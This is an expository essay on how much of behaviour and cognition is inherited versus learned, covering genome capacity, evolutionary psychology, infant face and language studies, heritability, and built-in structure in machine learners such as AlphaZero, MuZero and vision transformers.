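Zador's calculation rules out a genome that lists every connection in a human brain. It also rules out inheriting any other patternless information that takes more than a few billion bits to record. A large brain's wiring has to come from some mixture of rules, chance and experience, but the calculation doesn't give the proportions.

A single behaviour may need very little of this capacity. At 32 bits per number, the smaller of the two digit-reading genomes needs about 20,000 bits. That is 0.0003% of what the human genome can hold, or 0.004% if only 8% of our DNA is useful. The comparison is loose, because a real genome has to build a network out of living cells. But the genome has so much spare room that its capacity gives us no reason to doubt that a mouse fully inherits how to dig its escape tunnel, or a spider how to build its web.

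However, limited capacity may make some instincts depend more on experience. The forum post on encoding the brain in DNA suggests that a genome can save space by relying on things every animal will encounter. In one of its examples, if parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, every child will learn the concept of a bear without the genome having to describe it. Natural selection would then favour an inherited tendency to learn from the right things, even where the genome had enough room for the whole behaviour.

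## The human mind and the blank slate

Evolutionary psychologists think that people inherit many tendencies to learn from the right things, each suited to a different kind of problem. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) make the case in "The Psychological Foundations of Culture", a chapter of *The Adapted Mind*. They argue against a modern form of the blank slate, which holds that because babies everywhere start out the same and adults differ between societies, the content of an adult's mind must come from society through a few general methods of learning. Steven Pinker popularized the argument against this view in *The Language Instinct* (1994) and *The Blank Slate* (2002).

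Some reviewers of *The Blank Slate*, including the biologist Patrick Bateson, thought Pinker was attacking a caricature. They had a point, since even Locke allowed for inborn faculties and Watson for some innate behaviour. A mind with no bias could not generalise, so any workable theory has to give a newborn some innate bias, and the disagreement is about how specialised that bias is.

### Too many possibilities

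Tooby and Cosmides argue that flexibility alone is useless. In their example, a person can do any of 100 things each minute, so there are 10,000 possible sequences of actions after two minutes, a trillion after six, and $100^{60} = 10^{120}$ after an hour. Nearly all possible ways of behaving would kill a person within weeks, so a flexible animal needs something to steer it towards the few that work. Learners have the same problem, because infinitely many grammars fit the sentences that any child hears.

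A mechanism can give better guidance if its job is narrow. A frog's bug detector can rely on features that insects share and most other objects lack. A mechanism that had to handle every conceivable problem could rely only on what is true in every conceivable world, which is almost nothing. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules, for jobs such as recognising faces, making friends and acquiring grammar. The philosopher David Buller summarises the field's claim as "hundreds or thousands" of modules.

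Much of this is Mitchell's argument about the unbiased learner, applied to bigger numbers. A general preference for simple rules would also narrow the possibilities, so to show that people need specialised biases, Tooby and Cosmides have to show that people get too few examples, or too little time, for general biases to be enough. Whether this is true could differ from one problem to the next.

Later work has weakened their evidence from artificial intelligence. In 1992 they pointed out that programmers had to build in a great deal of knowledge to make a robot pick up a drinks can, and they expected the same "logical inevitability" to apply to every new technology. Twenty years later a neural network called AlexNet learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object, though its designers had built in no knowledge of any particular kind. But it needed more than a million labelled photographs,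 so it doesn't show what a child could learn from less.

Tooby and Cosmides have a better argument about goals. A learner needs some sign that it has succeeded, and no single sign works for judging distance, choosing food and avoiding incest. Natural selection favors choices that leave more descendants, but an animal can't observe how many a choice will leave. The harm from inbreeding, for example, appears only in the next generation and only as a higher risk, so hardly anyone could discover it from their own experience. Yet people who grow up together are rarely attracted to each other as adults. The argument is a good reason to expect inherited aversions and desires, but a person could have many of them and still reason about them all in the same way.

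Pinker adds that different tasks need different measures of similarity. Someone trying to identify a word should treat it as the same whether a man or a woman says it, while someone trying to identify a speaker should ignore the word and attend to the voice. A single fixed measure would fail at one of these tasks. But a general learner could acquire both measures if it got some signal about which differences matter for each task. A neural network does this when programmers train it on both.

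Tooby and Cosmides also argue that a mind with both general and specialised mechanisms can do everything a purely general mind can do, at least as well. This is true only if the specialised mechanisms use few resources and rarely mislead. A strong bias in the wrong direction can be worse than a weak one, as in Turney's model.

People may need specialised knowledge without needing specialised mental machinery. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* contrasts the modular mind with a "library" model, in which general-purpose reasoning draws on inherited information about particular subjects. Both models solve the problem of having too many possibilities to consider, so that problem is no reason to prefer modules.

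### Faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu (*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, 1975) tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes and reported that the babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than scrambled faces or a blank outline. Most psychologists ignored the result because other experiments had found no preference for faces in babies a month old.

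Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe a repeat of an earlier experiment, with 24 newborns who were on average 37 minutes old. An experimenter slowly moved a picture of a face, a scrambled face or a blank in an arc around each baby's head, without being able to see which she was holding. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. The presence of a pattern therefore accounted for most of the difference, but the arrangement of the features mattered too.

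Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms to explain why the preference seems to vanish and return. One, present at birth, contains rough information about the layout of a face and makes babies turn towards anything that matches. The other learns what faces look like and begins to guide looking at about two months. In a separate test, five-week-old babies looked equally long at faces and scrambled faces, while ten-week-olds looked longer at faces. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues found in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* that the tendency to follow faces fades during the second month, which fits the idea of two mechanisms.

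Newborns' bias toward faces may come from a more general visual preference. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a review, describes an experiment in which newborns preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, whether or not the patterns looked like faces. Since a face has two eyes above one mouth, this preference would usually lead a baby to a face. However, *Face detection mechanisms* reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises also prefer face-like patterns before they have seen a face. Neither experiment's results require a detailed inborn picture of a face to explain them.

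Babies see faces from birth, so researchers have used monkeys to find out what happens without that experience. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. After a month of seeing only one kind, they could tell apart only faces of that kind, and had great difficulty relearning to distinguish the other. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) counted the study among findings that had overturned the view that face recognition comes mainly from long experience.

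Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They hand-raised three macaques while wearing welders' masks, so that the monkeys would not see faces, and compared them with four normally raised monkeys. By about 200 days, ordinary macaques have several "face patches", areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face patches or none. Their areas for hands, bodies and scenes were normal, and their response to hands was unusually strong. When the monkeys looked freely at 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, while all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces.

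Arcaro and colleagues explain why face patches develop in a predictable location without assuming an inborn face area. A newborn macaque's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field. Monkeys learn to look straight at faces because faces matter to them, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that handles the centre of vision, and face patches develop there. The reading area in the human brain seems to develop in a similar way.

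The two monkey studies conflict less than they appear to. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the preference for faces in Sugita's deprived monkeys was not statistically significant, although it was in the normally raised ones. Sugita also compared faces with objects, while the main test in the later study compared faces with hands, and the masked carers in that study had used their hands to feed and play with the monkeys every day. An animal could prefer faces to objects and still prefer hands to faces.

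Another gap in the evidence is that Arcaro and colleagues, to avoid spoiling the deprivation, showed no pictures of faces until the monkeys were 90 days old. If macaques have an early bias toward faces that fades, as human newborns seem to, it could have disappeared by then. The researchers accept that an inborn face area might have withered from disuse, but they think a predisposition that disappears without exposure to faces would be weak and hard to distinguish from learning. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review, reports that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal ones, even after the monkeys had seen faces. Early experience of faces is therefore necessary for normal face areas in macaques, but the evidence that looking at faces is entirely learned is weaker.

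Face areas appear early in human babies. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, 2024) scanned awake babies while they watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. At two to five months, three of the four regions examined already responded more to faces than to the other categories. The detailed analysis of these regions used only 33 babies of all ages, because babies move during scans. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (*Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, 2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 46 babies while they saw six pictures a second, every sixth one a face. A response that repeated once a second had to come from the faces. Babies under four months showed this response only when the pictures were brighter and the objects in them larger, so some earlier failures to find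 a response may reflect babies' poor eyesight.

In the largest of these studies, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 two-month-olds as they looked at pictures of twelve kinds of thing, including cats, trees and shopping carts but not faces. Of these infants, 101 provided usable data. Pictures of the same kind of thing produced similar patterns of activity in the visual cortex, even after the researchers allowed for colour, size and simple features of shape. The patterns also separated animals from other things, weakly at two months and much more clearly at nine. At every age, the patterns for rubber ducks grouped with those for animals, which suggests that the brain was grouping things by complicated features of their appearance rather than by knowledge of what an animal is.

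None of this evidence separates what babies inherit from what they learn in two months of looking. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 480 hours of visual experience by that age. In 2014, Sugden and co-workers found from head-camera recordings that faces were in view for about a quarter of young babies' waking time, which would make about 120 hours of faces. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open. They found that AlexNet matched the babies' brain activity better after training than before. Features that a general learner can extract from pictures therefore explain part of the activity, but babies might have inherited some of the same features.

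Brain scans can rule out some kinds of experience as necessary for a brain area to emerge. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports that areas for recognising scenes are present before babies can move around, so they don't depend on crawling. *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions* (2026) cites evidence that one face area is selective for faces by two months but becomes more selective throughout childhood, mainly by responding less to everything else.

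A face area might even develop from experience with things other than faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from AlexNet's training set. The network still developed units that responded selectively to faces, though they were less specialised than usual, and it could tell faces apart about as well as a normally trained AlexNet. Macaques that had seen plenty of objects but no faces did not develop normal face patches, so the network is not a good model of how these patches develop in monkeys. But it shows that finding face-selective cells in an animal that has never seen a face wouldn't prove that the animal inherited a face module.

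### Language

Pinker's main example is language, where he draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It holds that children reach the right rules even though what they hear is also compatible with wrong ones. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could conclude either that the first "is" moves or that the "is" of the main clause does. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

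Sentences that distinguish the two rules are rare. Legate and Yang (2002) searched recordings of speech to a girl called Nina and found 14 among 20,651 questions. Yet when Crain and Nakayama (1987) prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind, the children made many mistakes but never used the first-"is" rule. Ambridge and colleagues (2008) later found occasional errors of that sort, so children's preference for the right rule is strong but not absolute.

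Children evidently have a bias towards rules based on sentence structure, but the bias needn't be specific to language. People also organise plans into parts within parts, so a general preference for nested structure might be enough to explain it. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) gave a program a choice between flat and nested grammars and built in a preference for simple grammars that fit the data. Given speech addressed to one child, the program chose a nested grammar. The researchers had included nested grammars among the options but had not built in a preference for them.

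Neural networks are a harder test because they start without explicit grammars. Yedetore and co-workers (2023) trained two kinds of network on transcripts of speech to young children. The networks learned to predict words well, but on questions like the one about the barking dog they behaved more as if they had learned the first-"is" rule. A weak bias and the words a child hears were not enough for at least these networks to learn the correct rule.

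McCoy and Griffiths (2025) gave a network a stronger bias without changing its design. They defined a large family of artificial languages in which patterns such as repetition and nesting are common. They then trained a network on one language after another, using a few examples of each, and after each language they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next more easily. This "distilled" the bias into the starting weights, much as simulated evolution did in Midler and Vazquez's experiment. The network could then learn new artificial languages from far fewer examples than an ordinary network.

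The same starting weights helped much less with English. After training on more than eight million words of speech to children, the network predicted text only slightly better than one with random starting weights. The experiment shows that a learner can combine a strong bias with the flexibility to learn a real language, but it isn't evidence that children have this particular bias. The distilled bias was about abstract patterns rather than nouns and verbs, so it falls somewhere between a general preference for simplicity and the inborn grammar Chomsky proposed.

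The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, limits entrants to training language models on 100 million words of ordinary text, roughly the number a child hears by early adolescence. On some tests, the best first-year entry beat models trained on trillions of words. These results weaken the claim that a learner without an inborn grammar could not learn language from the amount a child hears. But the networks were trained on the same text many times, and young children master most grammar after hearing far fewer than 100 million words. Children can also see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak, which the networks cannot.

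New sign languages show what children do when their language input is much poorer. From the late 1970s, schools in Managua brought together deaf Nicaraguan children who had no shared language. Their teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children developed signs among themselves, and each new group of pupils learned from the last. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) asked ten signers from each of three successive groups to describe a cartoon cat rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke showed the rolling and the downward movement in a single gesture, and the first group of signers usually did too. Later groups mostly used one sign for rolling and another for going down, as spoken languages use separate words.

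The younger signers had added a kind of structure that was rare in the signing they saw. This is among the best evidence that children contribute something of their own to language. That contribution could still be a general habit of dividing things into reusable parts. In an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), adults learned made-up words for moving coloured shapes, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. Within ten rounds the words had developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, provided the researchers removed duplicate words between rounds. The adults already spoke a language and may have borrowed the idea from it.

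Deaf children who grow up in hearing families without a sign language invent gestures with some consistent order, but these systems remain much simpler than a full language. Whatever bias children inherit seems to produce a full language only with a community and several successive groups of learners.

### Catching cheats

Cosmides's own experiments concern social exchange, in which people give something to get something. Exchange would not last if people could not spot cheats, so Cosmides predicted that people have a special mechanism for spotting them. To test this, she used a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason had devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must say which cards need turning over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but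 usually no more than a quarter of people get it right.

In 1989 Cosmides gave students puzzles about imaginary tribes. In one, cassava root is a prized food that only married men may eat, and married men have a tattoo. Each card represents a man, with what he eats on one side and whether he has a tattoo on the other. Some students got the rule the other way round, so that the logical answer no longer exposed cheats:

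| Rule | Cards that logic requires | Cards that could expose a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| If a man eats cassava, he must have a tattoo | Eats cassava, no tattoo | Eats cassava, no tattoo |
| If a man has a tattoo, he must eat cassava | Tattoo, eats something else | Eats cassava, no tattoo |

About three-quarters of the students correctly answered the first version, but only about a fifth did when the story presented the same rule as a description of what people in different places eat. With the rule reversed, about two-thirds still chose the cards that could expose a cheat, though this was logically wrong. The students had never heard of these tribes, so familiarity with the rule can't explain the result.

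Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already offered a broader explanation in 1985, that people learn from experience how permission works in general, whether or not anyone gains from breaking the rules. People also do well on safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, though nobody cheats anyone by leaving the gloves off. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a second mechanism, for avoiding danger. Stone and co-workers (2002) found a man with brain damage who solved 70% of the safety puzzles but only 39% of those about social exchange, while people without brain damage did about equally well on both. This result is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for permission, but it comes from one patient with extensive damage.

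The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the puzzles differ in logic as well as content. People given a rule that cassava-eaters must have tattoos have to check whether cassava-eaters comply, whereas people given a claim that cassava-eaters do have tattoos have to check whether the claim is true. Dan Sperber and co-workers suggested in 1995 that people turn over the cards that the story makes relevant. They wrote stories with no exchange or permission in them, including one about whether any woman had had a child without having had sex, and most people solved the puzzles. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a cheat detector.

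Even if adults do have a cheat detector, it might not be innate. The students Cosmides tested had about twenty years' practice at swapping things and resenting people who gave nothing in return. Because her rules were unfamiliar, they couldn't remember an answer, but they could still use what they had learned about exchange in general.

### Specialisation that comes from development or culture

*Rethinking Innateness* (1996), by Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates, Mark Johnson and three co-authors, argues that development can produce specialised mechanisms from much less specialised beginnings. Genes could in principle specify the strengths of individual connections, which would amount to inborn knowledge. They could also specify the brain's general architecture, such as which areas connect to which, or the timing of its growth. Elman and his co-authors thought that genes rarely specify connection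 strengths in the human cortex and shape it mainly through architecture and timing. The book treats newborns' tendency to follow faces, which Johnson had helped to discover, as a small bias that gives the learning brain the right input.

Part of their evidence came from the laboratory of Mriganka Sur, where researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. This suggests that input can determine much of what a piece of cortex becomes. Their evidence about timing has held up less well. Elman had found that a network learned complicated sentences only if its memory started small and grew, but Rohde and Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks learned at least as well with a full memory from the start.

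Cecilia Heyes, a co-author of *Sinking In*, goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She thinks genes give babies a friendly temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general learning. In her view, adults have specialised mechanisms for imitating, understanding other minds and probably using language, but they acquire these from other people, as they acquire reading. The visual word form area, a brain region that becomes specialised as people learn to read, shows that a specialised mechanism in adults need not be genetic.

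Evidence on imitation increasingly supports Heyes's view. Oostenbroek and co-workers (2016) tested 106 babies on a range of gestures four times between one and nine weeks of age and found no sign of copying, although textbooks had long reported that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Pyers and Senghas (2009) reported that some of the first Nicaraguan signers, by then adults, had trouble with a test of understanding other minds that most children pass by about five. To pass, a person must predict where someone who was away when an object was moved will look for it. The signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and did better two years later, after learning more of them. Language clearly helps with such tests, but people may understand something about other minds without being able to pass them.

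Tooby and Cosmides anticipated a theory of this kind. They call it a shell game to say that useful knowledge comes from other people without explaining how those people got it. Heyes answers that ways of thinking can evolve by cultural selection. Groups that happen to teach children a more useful way of thinking do better, or others copy them, so nobody has to work out the mechanism in advance. That answers the objection in principle, but there is no historical record of how the ability to understand minds developed and spread, as there is for reading.

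Differences between societies don't prove that behaviour is learned. Tooby and Cosmides imagine identical jukeboxes built to play a song determined by their location and the date. Every jukebox in Rio would play one song and every jukebox in Beijing another, and one that was moved would seem to adopt the local music, though none had learned anything. Some human customs might similarly be inherited responses to local conditions. To distinguish such responses from learning, researchers need to know whether people who move keep their old habits or change in ways that their new neighbours haven't shown them.

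### Did human instincts get weaker?

Tooby and Cosmides agree with the psychologist William James that people have more instincts than other animals, and that these instincts make them flexible. Loeb (2025), in *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?*, proposes instead that human flexibility came from evolution weakening many instincts without removing them. In this account, people then had to invent rules for mating, raising children and preparing food, and could change those rules within a generation or two. In Turney's terms, selection would have weakened inherited biases, as it does in models where the environment changes too fast for fixed behaviour.

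Loeb's main example is smell, which governs much of the social life of other mammals. People have less than 5% as many smell receptors as dogs, and many of their genes for detecting pheromones (chemical signals between members of a species) no longer work. But those genes began to fail about 23 million years ago, so other apes share much of the loss. The loss therefore can't by itself explain why only humans built large cultures. Loeb also takes people's enormous interest in sex and cooking as a sign that they lack instincts for them, though a strong instinct would seem to explain the interest in sex at least as well.

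Walking shows how hard it is to tell a weaker instinct from one that learning has built on. Loeb contrasts a foal, which can walk almost at once, with a child, who has to learn. Yet newborns make stepping movements when held upright, and Dominici and co-workers found in 2011 that toddlers keep the newborn's two basic patterns of muscle activity and add two more. Tooby and Cosmides would also want evidence that whatever replaced an instinct worked better, since selection would otherwise have kept the instinct. Loeb suggests comparing smell-receptor genes in living and extinct humans, which could date some of the losses but would not show that they led to culture.

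### What heritability measures

Twin studies may seem to offer a shortcut through all this. Polderman and co-workers (2015) combined results for 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 49%. That does not mean that the traits are half innate. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that goes with differences in their genes:

$$H^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

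where $V_P$ is how much the trait varies and $V_G$ is the part of that variation due to genes. Suppose genes contribute 1 unit of variation in some skill and upbringing contributes 3, so heritability is 25%. If better schools cut the contribution of upbringing to 1, heritability rises to 50%, although nobody's genes have changed and children still learn the skill in the same way.

Reading ability is highly heritable in countries where almost every child goes to school, but nobody is born able to read. The number of fingers on a hand has very low heritability, because most people who lack a finger lost it in an accident. An instinct that selection had made identical in everyone would involve no genetic differences, so its heritability would be zero. Evolutionary psychologists are mostly interested in traits of this kind, and researchers can learn very little about them from twin studies.

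### What remains in dispute

The case for inherited specialisation is strongest for what people want and notice. People need some inherited standard of success before they can learn from their successes, and newborns' eyes follow a face further than a scrambled one. These biases may be broader than they look. Newborns may be drawn to top-heavy patterns in general, and the attention people pay to snakes may also reflect a broader bias. The evidence is much weaker for inherited ways of reasoning about particular subjects, such as cheating. Language is the most difficult case, because children favour some kinds of rule but researchers don't yet know how general that preference is.

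Experiments could test some of this. Testing face-deprived macaques in their first weeks would show whether they begin with a preference for faces that later fades. To study language, researchers could train a network on what one child sees and hears. If it learned the rules that children learn, a child would not need an inborn grammar, though children might still have one. If it failed, the missing ingredient could be an inborn grammar or a better general method of learning.

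## Built-in structure and learning in machines

Machines are a good place to look for both ends of Turney's scale because programmers can list most of what they build in, whereas nobody can list everything a baby is born with. The best-known candidates for pure learning are programs that play board games.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It had learned partly from games between people. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and beat the strongest earlier version by 89 games to 11. Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). DeepMind described both programs as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank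 slate.

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A tree search then explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly, and produces a revised set of probabilities. During training the program runs 800 of these explorations before each move and plays both sides until the game ends. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

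$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result, $v$ is the predicted result, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ are the move probabilities from the search and the network. The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to match the search's move probabilities. The third penalises large weights regardless of what happened in the games, so even the training formula contains a bias.

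The weights of AlphaZero's neural network started out random. AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

The programmers had supplied quite a lot before the first game:

| Built in | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
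| The rules, including legal moves and who has won | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs laid out as a grid that matches the board | Yes | Yes |
| Convolution, which looks for the same patterns everywhere on the board | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated and reflected boards treated as equivalent | Yes | No |
| Search settings | Tuned for Go | The same for every game, apart from the amount of random exploration |

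Silver and colleagues' paper lists the knowledge of each game that AlphaZero used. They used "tabula rasa" to mean that the program had no human games to study and no advice on strategy.

Tree search greatly strengthened AlphaGo Zero's play. With it, the program had a rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. When the network chose moves without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo. This gap understates the search's contribution, because the network had learned by imitating the search.

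The built-in symmetry was less important. AlphaZero did not use it, but still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero had played about four times as many training games, so more data may have made up for the missing knowledge.

### Marcus and Sutton

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the programs were nothing like blank slates. He treats a mind as the product of its innate algorithms, representations and knowledge, together with its experience. A blank slate would have no innate knowledge or representations, and only the simplest algorithm for adjusting itself. AlphaZero had innate algorithms, representations and knowledge. Its designers also knew which structure would suit each game. For example, they left out rotational symmetry for chess because rotating the board does not produce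 an equivalent position.

Marcus points out that an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate. It received the pixels on the screen, the score and a set of joystick moves, but no rules and no tree search. Marcus assumes that this program could not have mastered Go, and concludes that AlphaZero succeeded partly because it had more built in. Nobody had published a test of that assumption, but AlphaGo Zero's low rating without its search makes it plausible.

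Marcus also predicted that a system able to handle both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than either program had, but this prediction has held up less well. In 2020 Julian Schrittwieser and co-workers at DeepMind described MuZero, which learned to predict how a game would unfold instead of using the rules to simulate it. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set records on Atari games. MuZero had fewer built-in parts than AlphaZero, though it still had tree search and convolution.

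The best-known case for building in less is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. His essay doesn't mention Marcus, but amounts to a reply. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision all made the mistake of building in human knowledge. This helped at first and then held progress back, until methods that relied on search and learning overtook theirs as computers became cheaper. He concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods" for discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered.

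Sutton counts tree search as a general method, while Marcus counts it as innate structure. These descriptions are compatible. Tree search contains no knowledge specific to Go, but it suits problems where an agent can work out the consequences of its moves and is of little use in many others. Sutton also accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution. Neither thinks a learner can start with nothing. They disagree about how specialised the built-in part should be, which is also the issue in the debate about human minds.

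Much of Sutton's history fits the earlier example of the bird judging how much food a bush holds, where the bird's inherited estimate mattered less with every observation. A program can quickly play millions of games against itself, while a person playing one game of chess an hour for eight hours a day would need about 15,000 years to play 44 million. With that much data, a strong bias adds little and may do harm if it is wrong. But a young ibex on a cliff, to use Marcus's example, can't learn by falling thousands of times.

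### Learning without human data

Language models seem to go against Sutton's advice, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect this to change. They argue that useful human data is running out and that imitating people can't produce discoveries beyond what people know, so future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods.

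One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to mark its attempts. People supplied only about a thousandth of the proofs, but AlphaProof still started from them. Silver and Sutton also quote the Chinese company DeepSeek on how reinforcement learning taught a model to reason, but that model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. In a footnote, they say that experience and human data are "not exact opposites", and give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience that includes people.

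A learner of this kind still needs a reward. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as exam results or a user's heart rate, rather than on an expert's opinion of what the system did. They suggest that a second network could choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal, and adjust them when the user is dissatisfied. This would reduce the role of human judgement, but somebody would still have to decide what that network should aim for. Natural selection has to supply animals with something similar, as Tooby and Cosmides argued.

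Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is trying to put these ideas into practice. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). By June it had arranged to use Google's computers to build what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for one of the company's investors, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to learn everything from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

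Even if the plan works, the result won't be pure learning in Turney's sense, because whoever builds that world decides what the system can observe, what it can do and which lessons come first. As Kahn explains, the person training a reinforcement learner also sets its reward. A well-designed world could contain as much human knowledge as a library of human games, though the knowledge would be less obvious.

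Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world will therefore always be approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it. If they are right, this is a reason to keep complex machines away from the instinct end of the scale too.

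### How design sets the strength of bias

Designers can greatly reduce the number of weights a vision network has to learn by building in structure before training. Suppose one layer turns a picture of 32 by 32 pixels into another grid of the same size. If every output can depend on every pixel, the layer has about a million weights to learn ($1{,}024^2$). If each output depends only on the three-by-three square around it, there are about 9,200. A convolutional layer has only nine, because it uses the same weights at every position. This sharing makes sense because an edge or a corner looks much the same wherever it appears.

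A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a much weaker bias of this kind. Alexey Dosovitskiy and co-workers adapted it to pictures in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2021). Their network cuts a picture into square patches, and each patch can draw information from any other. It has to learn from the data which patches are neighbours. When the researchers trained it on about 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few percentage points lower than convolutional networks of similar size, but it outperformed convolutional networks when trained on 300 million.

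Stéphane d'Ascoli and co-workers (2021) built a network between a convolutional network and a transformer. Its layers started out behaving roughly like convolutions, but this was a soft inductive bias, because training could change them into ordinary transformer layers. The bias helped most when data were scarce. Trained on 5% of the 1.3 million photographs, the network recognised 48% of test pictures, compared with 35% for an ordinary transformer. When both were trained on all the photographs, the scores were 81% and 80%, a difference of between one and two percentage points before rounding.

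Strong biases need not become a handicap when there are enough data. In 2023 Samuel Smith and co-workers at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on up to four billion labelled images and found that they did about as well as transformers trained with similar computing power. Convolution's bias seems to suit photographs, so a network loses little by keeping it. The structure that Sutton criticises tends to be more specific, so it can be wrong in more ways.

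### Chicks and networks with the same view

Four billion pictures is far more than any animal sees, and people often cite such figures as evidence that brains must have much more built in than networks do. The comparison is unfair if the animal and the network have seen different things. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues have tried to make it fairer by raising newly hatched chicks in bare chambers, where the only object appears on a screen, and building copies of the chambers in a video-game engine.

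In a 2023 study with Lalit Pandey, they moved a simulated camera around the virtual chamber and used the 80,000 images it recorded to train transformers. They used no labels and only trained the transformers to represent images from nearby moments in similar ways. Like the chicks, the transformers could then recognise the object from new angles. A chick's success at this task therefore doesn't require more built-in knowledge of objects than a transformer has.

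However, the networks had two advantages. The rule about nearby moments is a useful bias, because what is in front of an animal rarely turns into something else within a second. The researchers also had to train a simple classifier on labelled images to get an answer from each network, whereas the chicks walked towards the object they recognised.

In 2024, Manju Garimella and colleagues from the same laboratory reported a harder version, in which chicks saw one object against one background and then had to recognise it against others. All the chicks succeeded. The researchers also had several kinds of network control simulated chicks in a matching virtual chamber, and none of the networks succeeded. They had learned the object and its background together. Chicks may be born with a tendency to separate objects from backgrounds, or they may learn in a better way, but we can't tell which from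 this experiment.

### Machines that never learn

Pure instinct is much easier to build than pure learning. A thermostat with a fixed setting turns the heating on whenever the temperature falls below 19 degrees, and nothing that happens to it will change that rule.

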